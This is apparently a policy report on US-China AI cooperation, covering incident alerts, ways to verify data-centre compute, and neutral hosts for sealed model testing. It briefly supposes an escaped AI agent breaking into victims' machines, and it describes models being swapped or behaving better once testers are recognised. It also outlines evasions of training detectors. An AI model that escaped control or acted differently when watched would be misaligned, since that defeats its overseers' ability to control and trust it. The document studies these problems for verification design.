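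A rival that receives an alert also learns that a company's safeguards failed, and perhaps that the company has an unreleased model able to break into well-defended systems. But concealment can fail. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Moscow then had to admit both the accident and the delay. Hiding an escaped agent may fail in the same way, because the agent leaves traces on the victim's machines. The sender can limit what it reveals by describing what the agents did to those machines and leaving out how the company built the agents.

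So far the channel seems to exist only on paper, and the two presidents have already benefited from announcing it. In that state it could do harm, because American officials who expected an answer and heard nothing might read the silence as hostile when China had simply never assigned anyone to the line. Each government could show that it is serious by naming the office that will answer and exchanging a test message every week. A test message gives away no information and commits neither side to anything, so a government that ignores one in calm times is unlikely to answer in a crisis.

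## What can each side check for itself?

A government that sends a test message over a hotline soon knows whether the other side has answered. Most promises about AI are harder to check. If Beijing said that a data centre in Inner Mongolia was serving customers rather than training a new model, Washington could photograph the building, but the photograph would not show what the computers inside were doing.

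The table lists some ways a government can verify a claim, starting with those that need the least help from the other side.

| Measure | How the other government checks it | What it reveals | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Reads it | What a company promises | Yes |
| Published model weights | Downloads and tests the model | A great deal about that model, nothing about unreleased ones | Yes |
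| Declared data centres | Satellites, electricity and chip sales records, spies | Location and rough size | Mostly, for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Counts chips, traces cables, interviews staff | Hardware, layout and whatever inspectors remember | Soon, if both sides agreed |
| Sensors and limits on cables | Measures power or data traffic | Whether the chips are training a model | Small tests and simulations only |
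| Sealed recomputation | Repeats a random sample of the work in a sealed computer | Whether the work matches the declaration | Prototypes of some parts |

### Public acts

Anyone can read a company's safety policy and see which dangers would stop a release, but not whether the company follows the policy. Published weights are better evidence, because a foreign laboratory can run its own tests on the model.

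*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a government testing only what companies sell would not discover a secret use of AI, such as a large hacking operation. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them a better-behaved model. Testers who have downloaded the weights avoid this problem, because the developer never sees their questions.

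Many Chinese companies are therefore easier to check than the leading American ones, but Washington cannot learn anything from a published model about any better one that the same company has not released.

### Satellites and sales records

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with some arms treaties using only satellites and, presumably, spies. Under other treaties, they also declared the number, type and location of their weapons and checked each other's declarations with satellites and inspections. In 1972 they promised not to hide missiles from each other's satellites. The United States and China could likewise declare their large data centres and promise not to disguise them.

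Large data centres are hard to disguise because they need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips give off about 10 MW of heat. The chips would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it would need as many cooling towers as a much larger building usually has. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has coolers like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

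Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do.

Sales records help because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI tied only 15% of the chips to specific sites, but it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal.

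### What could a 100 MW site train?

Suppose China declares a data centre that draws 100 MW, and American satellites confirm its size. Assume that each accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site then holds

100,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 accelerators.

A chip of the H100 generation can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site could do

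71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The site could do that many in about eight days. In 90 days it would pass 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a training run.

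The answer depends on the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten allow only about 1 kW for each H100. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips need about 2 kW each, including servers and cooling, and do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That speed about doubles if the developer trains with less precise, 8-bit numbers.

| Hardware | Accelerators at 100 MW | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
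| H100 at 1 kW | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Blackwell at 2 kW | 50,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Blackwell at 2 kW, 8-bit numbers | 50,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

An American analyst who knew only the site's power use would have to allow for the highest figure, about three and a half times the lowest. China could narrow the range by declaring which chips it had installed, and sales records might confirm part of the declaration.

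Even an exact figure gives only an upper limit on the computing used for training. The same electricity use could come from training one model with 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, training ten smaller models, or running a chatbot service without training anything. If the operator served customers with 90% of the computing and secretly trained a model with the rest, that model would still get slightly more computing than GPT-4 did. The Americans would need access to the site to find out what the chips are doing.

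### Inspections

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. Seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned the tests they could detect from a distance but still allowed underground tests.

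AI inspectors could count accelerators, compare serial numbers with sales records and see how the cables connect the machines. They could establish whether the 100 MW site held 50,000 new chips or 71,000 old ones, but they couldn't tell what a chip was calculating by looking at it.

Inspectors could also interview staff, and governments could protect employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues think these methods need relatively little preparation but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret training run would be taking an enormous risk.

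Inspection rules for AI would need frequent revision. AMC Insights (2026), which proposes an international AI inspectorate, notes that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely work, but AI changes every 6 to 24 months.

The inspected side, meanwhile, worries that human inspectors will remember what they see. A Lawfare article argues that software is safer than a human inspector because both sides can read every line of its code beforehand and confirm that it keeps only what it needs. OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how two parties can inspect such code together.

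### Is the site training a model?

Chips that train a large model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, repeating the cycle about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle, while chips that answer customers' questions produce no such regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main power supply. With readings at least twice a second, the simulated meter detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

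They also tried eight ways to disguise training. Only one worked, which was drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to produce an equally good model. The meter detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

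In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 to detect hidden training. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and one of them caught only 43% of the training when an operator used a disguise missing from its examples. Kimpson's detector learned only from examples of permitted work and flagged everything else. It found all 188 periods of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

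If every chip in the 71,000-chip data centre gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 8,000 false alarms an hour. Because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, inspectors could choose to ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them together. An experiment with one chip cannot show how well that would work.

An operator could also cheat during the detector's calibration. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed one of the disguised runs completely. It also raised no false alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

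Inspectors could instead try to make large training runs impractical by capping the data that groups of chips can exchange. Groups that train one model have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas groups that serve customers can work almost independently. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two connected machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between them. Answering questions and making images or videos stayed below 1 megabyte a second, so a cap at that level would allow these services and block ordinary training.

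Developers can reduce communication during training by letting each machine work alone for hundreds of steps before it shares results. In the test, this cut the data sent between the machines from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send at the proposed cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the cap withstands this method, but better methods could weaken it. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception that operators could try to abuse.

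### Confirming a claim without revealing the model

Suppose the American inspectors want to know which model the site is running. The Chinese company will not hand over the weights, but it can hand over a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file containing them. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. So if the company shows the inspectors a file months later, it can prove that the file is the one it had when it handed over the hash.

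Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would fit into a check with four steps:

- The device sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the inspectors.
- The company keeps the original data.
- Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
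- The company puts the matching data into a sealed computer, which repeats the work and reports only whether the results agree.

The company can monitor the inspectors' line with a simple piece of glass that splits the light in the cable, and so confirm that only hashes leave the building. The inspectors can check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1% of the company's records are false, a sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

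Repeating the work exactly is still difficult, because different chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation. The device also monitors only the cables, so it would not stop a secret training run inside the building, though it should make it hard to get the finished model out over the network.

Inspectors can check training in a similar way. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used. The inspectors then rerun a few stretches of the training to see whether each saved copy produces the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this method.

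Hashes could also make shared safety tests more credible. If a developer submitted a harmless model for testing and released a different one, the hashes of the two would not match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verifying the authenticity of evaluations as a separate problem from locating chips and ruling out large training runs.

### How long would it take?

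Researchers published two long studies of these methods in July 2025. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work

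They consider all six promising, but warn that states could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also note that a cheater will exploit the weakest part of the system. If monitors would catch 99% of secret training at declared sites but had only a 30% chance of discovering a hidden site, a government planning to cheat would use a hidden site.

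In the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They expected much less progress in verifying agreements on AI weapons, because armed forces will not let rivals examine the weapons closely.

Estimated lead times vary widely by verification method. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to design, manufacture and spread through the world's data centres. Engineers might design, build and install devices separate from the chips in as little as several months. That estimate excludes the time needed to negotiate where to put the devices and what to do when one gives an alarm.

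Cost estimates are rougher. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their hashing device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* aims for a full system that costs less than 10% as much as the AI hardware, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to install. If each accelerator costs $30,000, the 71,000 in the example cost about $2.1 billion, so the cost targets come to $210 million and $21 million. Nobody has built a complete system to show whether these targets can be met.

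Some of the hardware for these checks exists. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention prototypes of network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, from Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants in a recent workshop were still planning small demonstrations that would combine taps with a secure computer for checking the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype of the most ambitious idea, chips that start a large training run only after several governments have approved it with cryptographic keys.

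### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, partly because of doubts about verification. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, based on readings from distant seismometers. Many seismologists disagreed. They thought the rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbed more of the shaking than the rock beneath the Soviet site, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger from far away than an American bomb of the same size.

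The Americans wanted to measure Soviet explosions with a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers use electrical pulses to measure how quickly the cable shortens, from which they calculate the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which do not require foreigners to work near the bomb.

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try both methods in what became the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada. On 14 September an American team measured a Soviet explosion near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The experiment gave both sides direct measurements to compare with their seismic estimates. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

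Private scientists had already shown that such visits were possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers around the Semipalatinsk site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

Bucknall and colleagues rank verification among the safest subjects for rivals to study together, and they credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. When it began, the two governments had not agreed on how to verify the treaty, and neither had to accept the other's method in advance. They could argue about measurements instead of each other's honesty. Each side's scientists also learned what the other's equipment could and could not detect, which matters to a government that has to let that equipment in.

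An AI version could be much smaller. An American team could hide a training run among ordinary work on a few dozen H200s, which China can already buy under licence, and let Chinese visitors look for it with their own sensors. The teams would then swap roles. Using an old public model would keep company secrets out of the experiment, and a failure would not endanger anyone.

The nuclear experiment had the advantage that the two governments had already agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons, so the scientists knew what to measure. Washington and Beijing have no agreed limit on AI, and engineers could spend years perfecting a way to detect training only to find that the governments wanted to restrict something else. That is a reason to start with tools that would work for many rules. Waiting for an agreement is also risky, because a government that wanted limits after an AI disaster would need working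 equipment within months. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) therefore recommends that any American government project to build very powerful AI include a team that develops verification technology with foreign partners before there is an agreement to verify.

### Smaller sites

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100 MW for 90 days today would take about 33 MW after one year, 11 MW after two and 3.7 MW after three. During the third year, the site would become too small for satellites to find reliably. Faster chips would make this happen sooner.

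Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of verification do. Monitors on known chips work as well at small sites as at large ones, though there would be more sites to monitor. Governments could also track every new chip from the factory, so a hidden stock would gradually become obsolete.

How much this matters depends on the danger. If Washington mainly fears that China will overtake it, it needs to watch the largest sites, which will probably remain visible from space. If both governments fear a model that can help someone make a pathogen, smaller sites matter too, because such a model will need less and less computing, whatever the leading companies do. At the speed in the earlier example, 10,000 hidden H100s could already do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than it took to train GPT-4.

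### Secrets and back doors

Verification could help each side spy on the other. A device that records a data centre's traffic would give a spy a good way to steal a model, and an inspector who visits a military data centre may learn a lot about the military that has nothing to do with AI. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors could visit them later.

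Neither government can easily prove that a chip has no back door. Cankaya cites researchers who built hidden faults into a chip by changing its chemical make-up, without adding or moving any components. Specialists in nuclear verification have tried for three decades to build electronic equipment that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposes that each government bring its own computer to the sealed room, instead of looking for a chip that both sides trust. Both computers would do the same check, and no result would leave the room unless their results matched. Both sides would have to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

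Chinese officials already worry about back doors in American chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed making exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing is unlikely to accept verification features built into American chips, but it might accept a separate device that its own engineers helped build.

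### China's weaker position

Chinese officials have long argued that openness about nuclear forces favours the stronger side. A country with few missiles depends on its enemy not knowing where they all are. The Soviet Union similarly dismissed inspections as legalised spying for decades. It accepted intrusive ones only under Gorbachev, when its arsenal was about as large as America's.

China has a more specific reason not to disclose its AI chips. From a complete list, Washington could learn how many restricted chips had reached China despite the export controls, which companies had them and how many chips Chinese factories could make. American officials could use this to tighten the controls. Beijing might therefore refuse to declare its chips even if it had no secret training run to hide, and Washington would probably take the refusal as a sign of one.

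The two governments could reduce this problem by declaring only sites above a certain size and using sensors that report only whether a large training run is under way. Washington could also promise not to use the declarations to enforce its chip controls. Congress would probably object, since the promise would mean ignoring smuggled chips that China had admitted to having.

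## Does a neutral host make cooperation easier?

A neutral host is a third country or body that provides the venue, secretariat or testing facility for two rivals. For example, China might be more willing to give a list of its AI chips to Switzerland than to the United States. Swiss officials could check the list and tell the Americans only whether China's total was below an agreed limit. Each rival may trust the host more than it trusts the other, but the host is also another party that could leak information, take sides or give in to pressure, and how much harm it could do depends on its role.

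| Job | What it adds to direct talks | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a venue | People who cannot easily visit each other's countries can meet | Someone listens in |
| Convene and draft | Neither side has to work from its rival's agenda or text | The host slants the agenda |
| Run a secretariat | Work continues between meetings and after elections | Staff favour whoever pays them |
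| Hold or test sensitive material | Each side learns a result without seeing the other's model | The host leaks the model or falsifies the result |

### A place to meet

American and Chinese officials do not seem to need neutral ground. Their 2024 talks in neutral Geneva produced no decisions, while the incident channel came soon after their talks in New York. The venue probably mattered little either time, since by 2026 both presidents wanted something to announce.

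Xiao writes that American and Chinese experts have fewer chances to talk directly, and need to know that a technical discussion will not make later travel harder or cause problems for their employers. Xiao considers meetings in third countries or online essential for frank exchanges.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held their talks in neutral countries, with money from two private foundations. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings published this in April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. The experts may have helped bring about the Lima statement, but the United States had already made the commitment on its own in 2022, and outsiders don't know what persuaded China.

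The same teams met in Munich in February 2024 to work on their glossary, starting with six terms that included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions each government's agencies had already published, without trying to write new ones that both countries could accept. The comparison at least lets a negotiator see where the two differ.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The conveners include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. China Focus lists sessions at Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

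Two of those five sessions took place in China and none in the United States, so such meetings do not require a neutral country. Independent organisers and a location where everyone can get a visa may be enough.

### Who writes the draft?

If American or Chinese officials draft a joint statement, their counterparts will look for terms meant to disadvantage them. A neutral host can write the first draft instead and take objections from both sides.

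Singapore served as a neutral host in April 2025, when its government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries. Eight planners, including Russell and two Tsinghua professors, wrote a draft and revised it several times after participants commented. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Chinese researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab, among others. All of them spoke for themselves, not their employers.

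*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares some safety research to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. It also calls for research into secure facilities where outsiders could test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

A second conference in May 2026 produced a new version, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Its listed contributors included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas nobody from a large Chinese technology company was listed in 2025. Five of the 14 steering committee members worked at Chinese institutions and four at American ones. A Singaporean government agency supplied most of the secretariat, with help from Concordia AI in Beijing and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

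The 2026 text is more specific about some dangers that divide the two governments. It estimates that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. It recommends that testers deliberately retrain such a model for harm before its release, and that countries share reports of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. It also describes relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

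Agreeing on what to research is much easier than agreeing on what to forbid, and Bengio and colleagues stress that their text is not a policy document. Government institutes from Britain, Japan and South Korea took part both times, but neither list of contributors includes anyone from a US federal agency. Singapore has shown that employees of rival companies will work on a common text, but the US government has no obligation to consider it.

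Official talks have a different advantage, which an invitation from Singapore cannot provide. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October 2026 that they matter because they show that leaders in Beijing have approved the subject (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

### Secretariats and scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises research on AI risks for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat. Song and colleagues count 33 governments among its backers, and both the United States and China named experts to the advisory panel for the first full edition in January 2025. The US government reportedly declined to back the second edition in February 2026, although American researchers still worked on it. A secretariat outside both countries can evidently keep a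 project going after one of them stops backing it, but it cannot make that country's government use the results.

The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, published in July 2026. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

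The United States has also limited its involvement in the dialogue. It was absent from the 2025 launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. When all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026, it sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

Even with full American support, the UN dialogue might not suit the needs of the US and China. In earlier consultations, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Countries with little computing power have good reason to ask for more, but their requests will take up much of the agenda. Tanner and colleagues add that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

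### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded a permanent body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that WAICO is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement.

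Supporters of the new intergovernmental AI cooperation organization argue that a few rich countries should not decide the future of AI for everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The argument has some force because many developing countries have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing.

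Washington has several reasons to see WAICO as a rival project. China proposed it, hosts it and is leading its setup. Russia was a founding member, and Iran signed two weeks later. Participants in the Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that no Western country had joined by late July.

The United States is also recruiting partners through Pax Silica, a group that has worked since December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. George Chen of The Asia Group told Fortune (2026) that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. The State Department then drafted a letter warning partners that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of Pax Silica. The Jerusalem Post reports that the draft did not name China, but that Kazakhstan had alarmed officials in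 Washington by joining both groups. The Next Web noted that the letter had not yet been sent.

Another concern is that WAICO could gradually influence international standards. CEIAS, a European research institute, argues that organisations shape international practice by training officials and setting technical standards as well as by making rules. WAICO's members could get used to Chinese approaches there and then promote them in more influential bodies.

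The threat from WAICO may be smaller than it looks from Washington. Some participants in the Brookings discussion called it more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported in August that WAICO had not settled its leadership. It is still a poor candidate for neutral host, because Beijing would be unlikely to accept an equivalent body in San Francisco that Washington had proposed and 38 of Washington's partners had joined.

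Moving WAICO to Geneva would not satisfy the Trump administration either, because it objects to global governance of AI wherever the offices are. Michael Kratsios voiced that objection at a summit in India in February 2026 (The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg was slightly more open to coordination. He saw value in working with partners on "real-world harms" such as deepfakes, but said the administration had not decided how to do so, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

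### The institute near Vienna

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to create a neutral host. President Lyndon Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore the idea in 1966. Bundy negotiated for years with Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official. In October 1972, organisations from 12 countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, and Austria provided a former imperial palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, to house it.

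The founders designed it to survive political quarrels:

- Scientific academies and similar bodies joined, and governments did not. The US National Academy of Sciences held the American seat. This also let East Germany take part before Washington recognised it.
- The United States and the Soviet Union paid equal shares, the largest of any member.
- Gvishiani chaired the council, while an American, the Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa, was the first director.
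- The institute studied civilian problems that crossed borders or troubled many countries, such as energy, water and pollution.

Its best-known practical success was a computer model of acid rain. The model calculated how much sulphur from each country's power stations fell on every other country, and what it would cost to reduce the damage. European governments used it to negotiate the cuts in sulphur emissions they agreed in Oslo in 1994. It let them argue about the targets using the same set of calculations.

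Approval by scientists from both blocs did not guarantee that the institute's work was sound. They signed off on its huge 1981 study of the world's energy future, the work of more than a hundred scientists. Three years later, a critique by a former institute researcher showed that the computer models added little, because their results largely repeated the assumptions the scientists had fed in.

The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in the institute in 1982. It was cutting budgets, and some officials suspected that Soviet members were using the institute to obtain Western technology. The National Academy of Sciences withdrew, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the seat with private money. The institute continued with less funding and did most of its work on acid rain after the American government had left.

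That recovery was possible because the American member had never been the government. A private academy could not have replaced the State Department in a treaty organisation. An AI institute with the same design could probably survive a hostile president in Washington, but a Chinese academy could not easily stay if Beijing told it to leave. The institute's record supports using a host to convene meetings and run a secretariat. But the institute held no military secrets, so its record is little evidence of whether rivals would let a host handle their most valuable technology.

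### A test in a sealed room

Suppose the United States and China each want to know whether the other's newest AI models could break into a power company's network. Neither will give the other's testers access to an unreleased model, so they ask Singapore to run the test.

1. The two governments agree on the procedure, how hard the testers must try, and a pass mark. A model fails if it completes more than 10% of a set of attacks on imitation networks.
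2. Each government secretly writes half of the attacks and gives them to the host.
3. Each company delivers its model's weights on an encrypted drive, or lets the host send questions to the model remotely.
4. The host's staff run the test in a closed building.
5. Both governments receive the same message, "pass" or "fail", for each model. The host then wipes the drives.

A single pass-or-fail result reveals little about a model's score, but the governments could estimate the score by testing the model repeatedly with different pass marks. If scores run from 0 to 100, each result can halve the range in which the score must lie, so four results would narrow it to about six points (100 / 2⁴). The agreement should therefore allow only one pass mark for each model.

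The choice between weights and remote access shifts the danger from one party to another.

| | The company delivers the weights | The company gives remote access |
|---|---|---|
| What the host could see | The whole model, which it could copy | Every answer, which would show how capable the model is |
| What the company could see | Nothing during the test | Every attack, including those the rival government wrote |
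| How the company could cheat | By submitting a tamer model than it later releases | By switching models once it recognises the testers |

Comparing hashes would expose a swapped file but wouldn't keep the attacks secret. With remote access, an American company could record the Chinese attacks and pass them to the National Security Agency, and a Chinese company could do the same for its own government. Either government may therefore submit only attacks it is willing to reveal to the other, which would make the test easier to pass.

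### Who could lean on the host?

Singapore buys American weapons and lets American warships use its naval base, while China is its largest trading partner. Either government could quietly threaten Singapore. Spies from both would also try to recruit the testers, who may have relatives or future employers in one of the two countries.

Governments have wrongly trusted a company before because it was based in a neutral country. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. Chinese officials who remember this will want more than assurances from Switzerland or Singapore.

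Made-up numbers show how suspicion of the host weakens a result. Suppose one in five models is dangerous, and an honest test passes 10% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

Now suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing has pressed the host to pass every Chinese model. The chance that a dangerous Chinese model passes rises to 37%, and a model that passes then has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. Washington could still believe a fail, because a host under that pressure would never report one.

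Neither government appears to have accepted terms like these, or even publicly proposed them. The possible loss is too large compared with the gain. If a government values a successful test at 5 and the loss from the theft of its best model at 200, it should submit the weights only if it thinks the chance of theft is below 5/205, or about 2.4%, and few officials would be that confident in the security of a foreign building.

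American policy is also moving the other way. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the US government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and a classified process for deciding which models the arrangement covers. Tanner and colleagues report that Washington's hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 led even Pax Silica members to seek assurances that they could keep using American models. A government that worries about its allies' access is unlikely to send an unreleased model abroad for China's benefit.

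Chinese companies have less to lose when they plan to publish their models' weights anyway. But participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that some of these companies were moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure, so they may have more to protect in future. A public "fail" could also hurt their sales, and American officials would quote it.

Using two hosts instead of one would reduce the risk that every host gives in to pressure, but increase the risk of a leak. If each host has an independent 30% chance of giving in, the chance that both do is 9%. If each also has an independent 2% chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one does is about 4%. If each government brought its own computer, as Cankaya proposes for checking data centres, the host would only provide physical security. It would need no testers and would never open the model.

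### Is anyone neutral?

Few countries with the necessary expertise are independent of both powers. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, which formally places it in the American camp, but Chinese companies and a Chinese state research academy took part in its 2026 conference. A meeting only requires a host that both sides find acceptable. If Washington made its partners choose between the two camps, as the draft letter suggests, it could lose some of the hosts that Beijing still accepts.

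Britain will test how much a close American ally can achieve as host. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, and both signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. But the United States signed under Biden, and EconoTimes reports that Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global AI rules 11 days before Burnham's announcement.

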